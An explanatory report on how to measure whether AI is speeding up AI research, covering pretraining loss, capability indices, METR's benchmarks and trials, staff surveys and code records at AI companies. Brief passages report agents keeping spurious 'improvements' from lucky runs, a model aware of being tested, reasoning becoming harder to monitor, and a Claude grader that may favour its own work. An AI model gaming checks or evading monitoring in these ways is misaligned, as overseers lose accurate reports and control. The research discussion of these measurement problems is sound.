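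Techkoll describes an explanation proposed by three other METR researchers. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Both indices let models use as much output as they need, so progress in either skill can raise the score. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models. If gains came mainly from longer reasoning in one period and from better pretraining in the next, the index could rise steadily while loss first stalled and then dropped. METR published this as a hypothesis in an informal research note, and the general idea fits Kaplan's figures well.

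Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted each model's score on Epoch AI's index to its release date and the loss of its pretrained network, corrected for differences between tokenizers. Together, these account for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress (interval 35% to 75%).

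If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap could only put their effort into training after pretraining and longer reasoning. The estimate also implies that if a company doubled the pace of everything except pretraining, about half of its progress would speed up and the pretraining loss would not reflect it.

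### What a limit would do to the measure

Loss would become a worse measure if companies had to keep it above a limit. As 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's argument, a company can raise its measured loss with almost no downside. It could change how training winds down at the end, add objectives besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss, so nobody would complain. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss, because −ln 0 is infinite, but could be arbitrarily capable.

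Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained networks with much heavier reinforcement learning, and perhaps towards moving ordinary text prediction into the later stage. That could be dangerous as well as misleading. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and heavy training can amplify any flaw in an environment's grading. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together, those with stronger pretrained networks had lower misbehavior scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. However, OpenAI's models can do more without written reasoning as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this but thinks monitoring models can improve along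 with the models they check.

### From loss to labour uplift

Even a precise and honestly reported loss curve would not show why loss fell. One company might lower its loss by 0.10 by using nine times as much compute in its training run. Another might keep compute fixed and hire more researchers, who find methods nine times as efficient. A third might find the same methods without adding staff because AI made its researchers more productive. All three would have the same loss curve, but only the third company's would reflect labour uplift. A company with equally large uplift that applied all of it to reinforcement learning would have a flat pretraining loss curve.

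More data could rule out some of these explanations. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate better methods from larger runs. This matters because training compute alone has become a poor guide to a model's ability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says algorithms have improved so fast that loss now reflects a model's ability far better than total compute does. Losses on several kinds of text would also help, if they were corrected for tokenizers and dated by when each training run finished.

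A single loss value, such as 0.73, is compatible with any amount of labour uplift. If loss began to fall faster at equal training compute, researchers would be finding better pretraining methods faster than before, possibly because of AI. Estimating labour uplift would still require knowing how the company's staff and experiment compute had grown and how quickly loss would have fallen without AI.

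## Do benchmarks track the speedup?

Benchmark scores reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that pretraining loss misses. They are also closer to real work, since a model has to fix a bug or solve a problem. But most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, because the best models reach the top of the scale. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, scores went from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic. To follow progress for longer, researchers combine many benchmarks into an index.

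### Fitting a capability index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to fit the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

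The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose models A and B score 27% and 50% on an easy benchmark, and models B and C score 12% and 50% on a harder one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is one unit above A and C is two units above B, so C is three units above A. If the harder benchmark instead has a slope of 2, C is one unit above B. The program estimates each benchmark's slope from the scores of all the models tested on it.

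The scores don't determine the size of a unit or the location of zero. If we multiply every ability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten, the predicted scores stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore choose a reference point, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They concede that a value such as 2.6 means little by itself, and suggest comparing differences with a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or converting abilities into time horizons. In their data, a typical year of progress at the frontier, 0.55 units, multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. But equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going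 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Neither conversion shows how much a point adds to research output, and that amount probably changes along the scale. A few extra points may matter little while a model still needs constant supervision, but a great deal once it can run experiments overnight. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the step from a higher index to more research labour as a separate link in the feedback loop. Davidson thinks that a moderate recent rise in the index produced a large increase in labour, and that this link is stronger than it had seemed. If so, converting points into labour at the old rate would have underestimated the speedup.

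The value of a point also depends on which skills improved. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than expected from their index on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Two models with the same index can therefore differ in how much they help AI researchers.

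Anthropic's own index, AECI, uses a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch AI's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of the difference. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (ones in which a model acts by itself over many steps), while progress in mathematics does more to raise Epoch AI's index at the top end. Todd pays most attention to AECI because coding seems more important to the feedback loop. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of benchmarks important, because the doubled pace in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a change in the slope of AECI.

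### Testing AI on AI research

Some benchmarks test AI research directly. In 2024, METR used RE-Bench to give AI agents and human experts the same machine learning engineering problems. The agents did better when time was short, but the experts overtook them when given more. Other research benchmarks soon became too easy. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

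*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because METR ran out of difficult tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, was already near the upper limit of what the old set could measure, so METR added much longer tasks.

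Long tasks are expensive to calibrate, because timing people on a week-long task means paying several experts for a week each. METR relies on estimates for its longest tasks. Programs can't grade open-ended tasks, so people have to judge each answer. As models improve and have to be tested on longer and more open-ended tasks, measurements of their ability depend more on human judgement.

### The expenditure horizon

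In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, based on the pattern it had seen in RE-Bench. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which the agent and a human expert would make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To find the horizon, METR plots the agent's progress against the cost of running it and its experiments, and finds where that curve crosses the one for the progress a person would make for the same money.

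METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that cutting training time by 1% takes a person about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, and METR used $2,500. It then ran six agents, starting from the contest's 78th record, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds.

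GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to speed up training, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final code. Training times vary slightly by chance, and these agents had kept changes that coincided with lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all the runs, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time, the best agent kept up with a person until it had cut about 1.2%, or one second.

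Running the agent again would not double the gain. METR explains this with a model of apple picking. An agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, just as a short person can reach only the lower branches. The first agent finds most of those improvements, so a second, identical agent finds few more. A human expert can still find the rest.

The horizon is also larger than the amount a company would save. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for its first $500 and another 0.2% for the next $2,500. Its horizon is $3,000, because a person would also need $3,000 to achieve 1.2%. But a sensible company would stop the agent after $500 and go back to paying people. It would save $2,000, because a person would have needed $2,500 to achieve the first 1%.

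These figures are rough. METR calls its estimate of the human cost highly uncertain, though it thinks an error there would affect the horizon more than it would affect the estimated efficiency gain. The method works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, but some research consists of months of failure followed by a breakthrough. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they train their models on NanoGPT, and such training could distort the result. METR's agents also wasted computing power, with experiments making up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup would make the same improvements cheaper but doubts it would lead to much larger ones.

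METR concludes that agents running on mid-2026 models do not dramatically speed up progress on NanoGPT when working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the curves will never cross, so the horizon will no longer exist. METR notes that many definitions would count this as full automation if it happened across all of AI research.

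### What does a 52-fold gain imply?

Anthropic's own optimisation test shows a much larger gain. The company asks each new Claude model to make the same code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

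These numbers measure how fast the program runs, which is different from how fast a researcher works. A training run that used to take an hour would take 20 minutes with Opus 4's changes, 15 with the human's and just over one with Mythos Preview's. Suppose a researcher also spends three hours designing each experiment and studying its results. Replacing the human's version with Mythos Preview's would shorten the cycle from 3 hours 15 minutes to about 3 hours 1 minute, so the researcher would work about 8% faster. The company would benefit more from the compute it saved, since the same chips could do 13 times as many of these runs.

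It would get that benefit only on code with as much room for improvement as the test code. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on the starting code and that nobody should read it as a real training speedup. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants had already improved the code dozens of times, and the best agent beat a person by only about 1%. The models and budgets differed, but the starting code probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

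An AI company's engineers have probably tuned the program for its largest training runs with great care, while a script written for a single experiment may be very inefficient. If a tenth of the company's experiment compute runs code that Claude can make 52 times as fast, the company can do about 11% more experiments, and if half does, it can do nearly twice as many. Anthropic has not published this share, and without it the test result can't be converted into a research speedup.

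Public discoveries suggest a modest effect so far. METR looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026 in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). People were finding security flaws in software much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the discovery of optimisations had not dramatically accelerated. AI companies may have made optimisations that they keep secret.

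The test is better evidence about the models themselves. The starting code stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work in under a year.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested research judgement. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It gave various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

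Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

The two results can be combined. If researchers take a poor step at a fraction w of such moments, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in a share of cases equal to

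0.64 × w + 0.20 × (1 − w)

If one in ten of researchers' steps is poor, this comes to 24%. It exceeds 50% only if more than two thirds of their steps are poor, which is hard to believe of professional researchers. The calculation is rough because Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general, not for Mythos Preview alone.

A model that is usually worse than the researcher can still help if the researcher can recognise its good suggestions. The test did not measure how well people can do this. At one of the 129 moments, a good suggestion might have saved hours, but the researcher did not know at the time that the step was a mistake. Someone who always followed the model's advice would often replace a good step with a worse one.

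The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests Claude is getting better at small decisions within an investigation. Choosing which investigation to start is a different skill, and Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

How well AI does at research seems to depend on whether someone has supplied a way to score it. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and defined the score as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their experiments themselves and closed 97%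 in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents made less progress on the problem the score was meant to represent than the score suggested.

Claude also does well on many coding problems that have no clear specification. By May 2026 it succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

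But another instance of Claude decides whether each session succeeded, and it may favour work like its own. The same doubt applies to the test of research judgement, in which Claude compared Claude's suggestions with a person's. Anthropic itself thinks people are still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Models did poorly on two open-ended tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to the speedup.

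According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning improves models more at coding and mathematics than at choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024, but likewise warned that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

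There is still little evidence for this explanation. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, tested whether simple properties of tasks explain which ones AI finds easy. It found little or no support for any of the proposed explanations, though the author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method. METR has suggested that another reason agents do well on some precisely specified programming tasks may be that companies already train on similar ones.

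### From high scores to faster research

Most benchmarks contain tasks that a program can grade, because such tasks are cheap to run and give everyone the same result. Real research has fewer of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. AI agents also do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when a program checks whether it passes tests. In the NanoGPT trial, METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

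The time spent checking an AI's work can cancel much of the benefit of a high score. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours. An AI attempts it in almost no time, the researcher checks the result, and if it is wrong, the researcher does the task by hand. The table gives the speedup, assuming the researcher catches every error.

| Time needed to check the result | AI succeeds 80% of the time | AI succeeds 95% of the time |
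|---|---|---|
| None, because a program does it | 5 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 hours | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Raising the AI's success rate from 80% to 95% makes the researcher four times as fast if checking its work takes no time, but only about 20% faster if checking takes five hours. A benchmark would show the same 15-point gain in both cases. At Anthropic, Claude already produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Better AI reviewers could relieve it, but only if people trust them enough to stop checking everything themselves.

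Some of a researcher's work also lies outside every benchmark. Like any weak link, that part limits labour uplift however high the scores rise.

Benchmarks may greatly overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from index scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but the companies' tasks are also far messier than benchmark tasks.

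Benchmarks can also make AI look less useful than it is, because nearly all of them test a model working alone. An agent that improves NanoGPT by only 1% might still help an expert find a 5% improvement by quickly testing the expert's ideas. METR expects a person who uses AI well to do better than either could alone, though in at least one experiment people did worse with AI than without it. METR would like to plot a curve for people working with AI next to the curves for agents and for people. That would require an experiment in which some people have AI and others don't, which METR considers hard to organise but very informative.

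## Can trials and surveys measure the speedup?

The most direct way to measure labour uplift would be an experiment that gave AI to some researchers and not to others. Ideally, the same researchers would do the same projects with and without AI, and judges would rate the value of each result without knowing whether AI was used. But researchers would learn from the first attempt at a project, which would affect the second, so a company would have to assign AI at random to people or projects and compare the average results. It would also have to give everyone the same experiment compute. Otherwise the researchers with AI could run more experiments, and the measured uplift would include the benefit of the extra compute.

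No leading AI company has published such an experiment. One obstacle is that the more AI helps, the more work the company would lose by running the experiment. If AI normally doubles researchers' output and 50 of them gave it up for three months, the company would lose as much work as one researcher with AI does in 75 months. If AI quadruples their output, it would lose about 112 months of such work. The researchers without AI would also still use code and results from colleagues who had it, which would make the difference look smaller. And it may take many months to find out whether a piece of research was worth much. Existing trials measure only how long software developers take to finish their tasks.

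### METR's two trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR 2026). The developers nevertheless believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because AI tools have improved so much since, but the developers' mistaken belief still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. If they thought a task took 80% of the usual time when it took 119%, they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, even though they had recorded their own hours.

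METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But in February 2026 METR called these results an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar AI from half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

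A few missing tasks can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 110 hours by hand and 83 with AI, a speedup of 1.33. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.11.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more of the people who would have lost most by giving up AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, this would also make AI look less useful. The result could be biased in either direction because some developers produced work of different quality with AI, and some worked on other tasks while an agent was running,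 so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks. It assigns them high speedups, gives them the same weight as the observed data, and gets a speedup of about 20%. The author deliberately chose high values and does not present the result as a best guess. Even so, the estimate could be too low for the heaviest users of AI, whom the trial was most likely to miss. Staff at AI companies probably resemble those users more than they resemble the developers who agreed to take part.

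### Speed and value

People choose different work when they have AI, so even perfect time records would not determine labour uplift. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people would do the work they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output is with AI than without it, when they can choose the best mix of tasks in each case. This last measure is the closest of the three to labour uplift.

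In METR's example, someone writes documents and makes changes to code. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. AI reduces a code change to one hour but doesn't help with documents. The value of the work is √(documents × code changes), so this person produces the most value by spending half the day on each. The table assumes a ten-hour day.

| | Documents | Code changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
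|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day's work before AI | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| A day's work now | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The value of a day's work rises from √5 to 5, a factor of 2.2. If a survey asks how much longer today's work would have taken without AI, the correct answer is 3. If this person also overestimates their speed as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, they will answer about 4.5. An honest person with an uplift of 2.2 can therefore give a survey answer about twice as large.

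The value uplift lies between the other two measures if people spend their time where it produces the most value. But METR notes that the order could reverse if people's beliefs about AI are wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks AI is good at a task may spend more time on it and produce less value.

Speedup can far exceed the gain in value when AI makes a task almost effortless. METR calls work that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. If the job took the engineer a month, that is a 48-fold speedup. But the engineer's work that month wasn't necessarily 48 times as valuable, since Anthropic says nobody would have done work of this kind without Claude.

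Some of the additional work may be very valuable, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article about METR's assessment of Anthropic, describes a researcher who said that staff skipped some experiments when coding a single idea could take two days. With AI, they try far more ideas. If one of these experiments leads to a better training method, it could be worth more than the work the researcher would otherwise have done.

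METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings without barring anyone from using AI. It had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimated speedups ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. They cover only new tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, and they probably overstate how much AI increased the value of the staff's work, perhaps by a lot.

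### Asking about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, to measure AI's effect on the value of their work separately from its effect on their speed. One question asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A third asked about value as a fraction. The median answers to these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3. Asked about value at different dates, respondents gave a median of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

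The wording of the questions affected the answers. METR meant the fraction to be roughly the inverse of the number of months, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because several people can't divide one person's work perfectly, but this did not clearly happen. Many respondents may have had only a rough sense that AI helps a lot and turned it into whatever number the question required.

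The sample is not representative. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that they had learned from its trials to distrust their impressions, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. The median of 1.3 for March 2025 is another reason for caution. Developers in METR's first trial believed at the time that AI was helping them by a similar amount, but their recorded hours showed a slowdown. The survey covered different people, but they may be recalling a similarly mistaken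 impression.

METR also asked people how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep AI for that month, and the median answer was 29%. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries and because most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

### From 1.5 to 12 at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger gains, but the company asked different groups different questions.

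| Period | Respondents | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median about 4 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff who voted in informal polls | Average about 12 |

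In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work. A thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong highlighted the Opus 4.5 figures, though its author suspected they were inflated. For Opus 4.6, individual answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain in productivity. Some of that spread may be real, since AI helps more with some jobs than others, but when answers vary this much, a median of 16 is weak evidence.

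The March 2026 poll had a larger sample and a more careful question. It asked how much more people produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If people answered exactly that question, their answers left out Cadillac tasks and might understate the uplift in value. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents had not thought carefully about the definition, and it expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4.

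Redwood Research thought the uplift was much lower. Its best guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55 across all work and 1.75 for research engineering, though it had low confidence in both. It also believed that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar figure for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, rising from 1.4 at the start of 2026 to about 1.6. These estimates are also judgements rather than measurements, so they can't settle the question.

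The figure of 12 is the least reliable. According to Brinsa, it comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The question was how much faster the most capable internal model made people at their own work. Cotra notes that the answer is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 10 that Anthropic's pace of progress seems to require. But the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

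### A survey that leaned the other way

People usually seem to overestimate how much AI helps them, but surveys can also understate its abilities. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, the same number as in the survey above, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

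METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, all would have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed it did.

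The survey's wording also suggested which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic told staff that their responses would help rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people initially answered higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but did not contact the people who had given the lowest answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no.

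METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and in the months since the release nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR recommended a larger survey sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

METR's broader objection was that a survey about replacing researchers can miss a large research speedup. If AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people still chose the direction of research, progress might be much faster even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

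### A corrected estimate

The trials and surveys suggest roughly how far to reduce the figures that Anthropic's staff reported. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. These errors are separate, because the developers in that trial didn't seem to change which tasks they did. The October figure also appears to be a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The mean for Opus 4.5 was at least 1.5 times the median, so it is reasonable to reduce the October figure by a similar factor.

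| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by staff | 4 | 12 |
| Divided by 1.5, if a few high answers raised the mean | not needed | 8 |
| Divided by 2.1, if people reported speed and not value | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Divided by 1.5, if they also overestimated their speed | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The first row is right if none of the corrections applies, and the last row is right if all of them apply in full, so the range is about 1.3 to 4 for March and 2.5 to 12 for October. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 is near the bottom of the March range. Kwa estimates an uplift above 2 for the following quarter, based on the amount of code that staff merged.

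The true ranges could be even wider, because the corrections come from other people, other tools and, in one case, only 16 developers. Someone who used one chatbot in 2025 and now manages a dozen agents may misjudge the benefit by a larger factor than before, or by a smaller one after more practice. METR also points out that nobody knows how to calculate the effect on a whole company from individual answers. If one person writes code ten times faster but a colleague still reviews it at the old speed, the average of their answers overstates how much faster they finish the work together.

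Even the surveys' range for October is too wide to settle the most important question, whether AI progress has at least doubled in speed. By Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 would make it nearly 3 times as fast.

The change in reported uplift between surveys may be more reliable than its level. If the same people overestimate by the same factor each time, the error cancels when their answers are compared. In METR's survey, the medians for March 2025 and March 2026 imply that uplift rose by about half in a year, but respondents gave both figures at once and had to remember the first. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also show whether their forecasts for 2027 match what they report in 2027.

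METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it less personally than the employees themselves. Redwood Research would prefer that an outside organisation question employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample.

New trials could avoid some of the problems with the last one. METR proposes short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI best, though the tasks might then be less like real work. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also stop developers from holding back tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same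 effect.

METR has also suggested asking people how much money they would accept to lose AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and their employer could see how much less they accomplished. A month is long enough to reveal slower coding and fewer experiments, but probably too short to show whether AI had led a team to better research.

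## What do work records inside AI companies show?

AI companies can learn something about how much AI helps from computer records of who wrote each line of code, how long each agent ran and how many experiments each researcher started. These records don't depend on employees' memory or enthusiasm, and they cover far more people than a trial could. But they count activity, so estimating labour uplift from them requires assumptions about how much that activity is worth.

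### Code at Anthropic

In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from low single digits before it previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic thinks the figure is conservative because the software that attributes merged lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include some that other programs generated automatically.

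The share of code written by AI depends heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% and put the share at about 50% for merged code, and probably closer to 90% if every useful script is counted, including those run only once. Google's figure is 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, according to TechSpot, but it is comparable with Anthropic's only if both companies count the same things.

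Even an exact share of code written by AI would not show how much time AI saves. Two engineers may both have Claude write 100% of their code, but one describes a change in a sentence and accepts the code after a quick look, while the other spends as long explaining and checking as it would have taken to type the code.

Anthropic's other figure is the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day. It hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer by itself. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. This is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people with many agents could account for much of the rise.

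Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the factor of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to inflate the count. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Worldwide, programmers saved about a billion changes on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on pace for 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software is unlikely to have grown 14-fold, which suggests that the volume of code can grow much faster than its value.

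### Success without corrections

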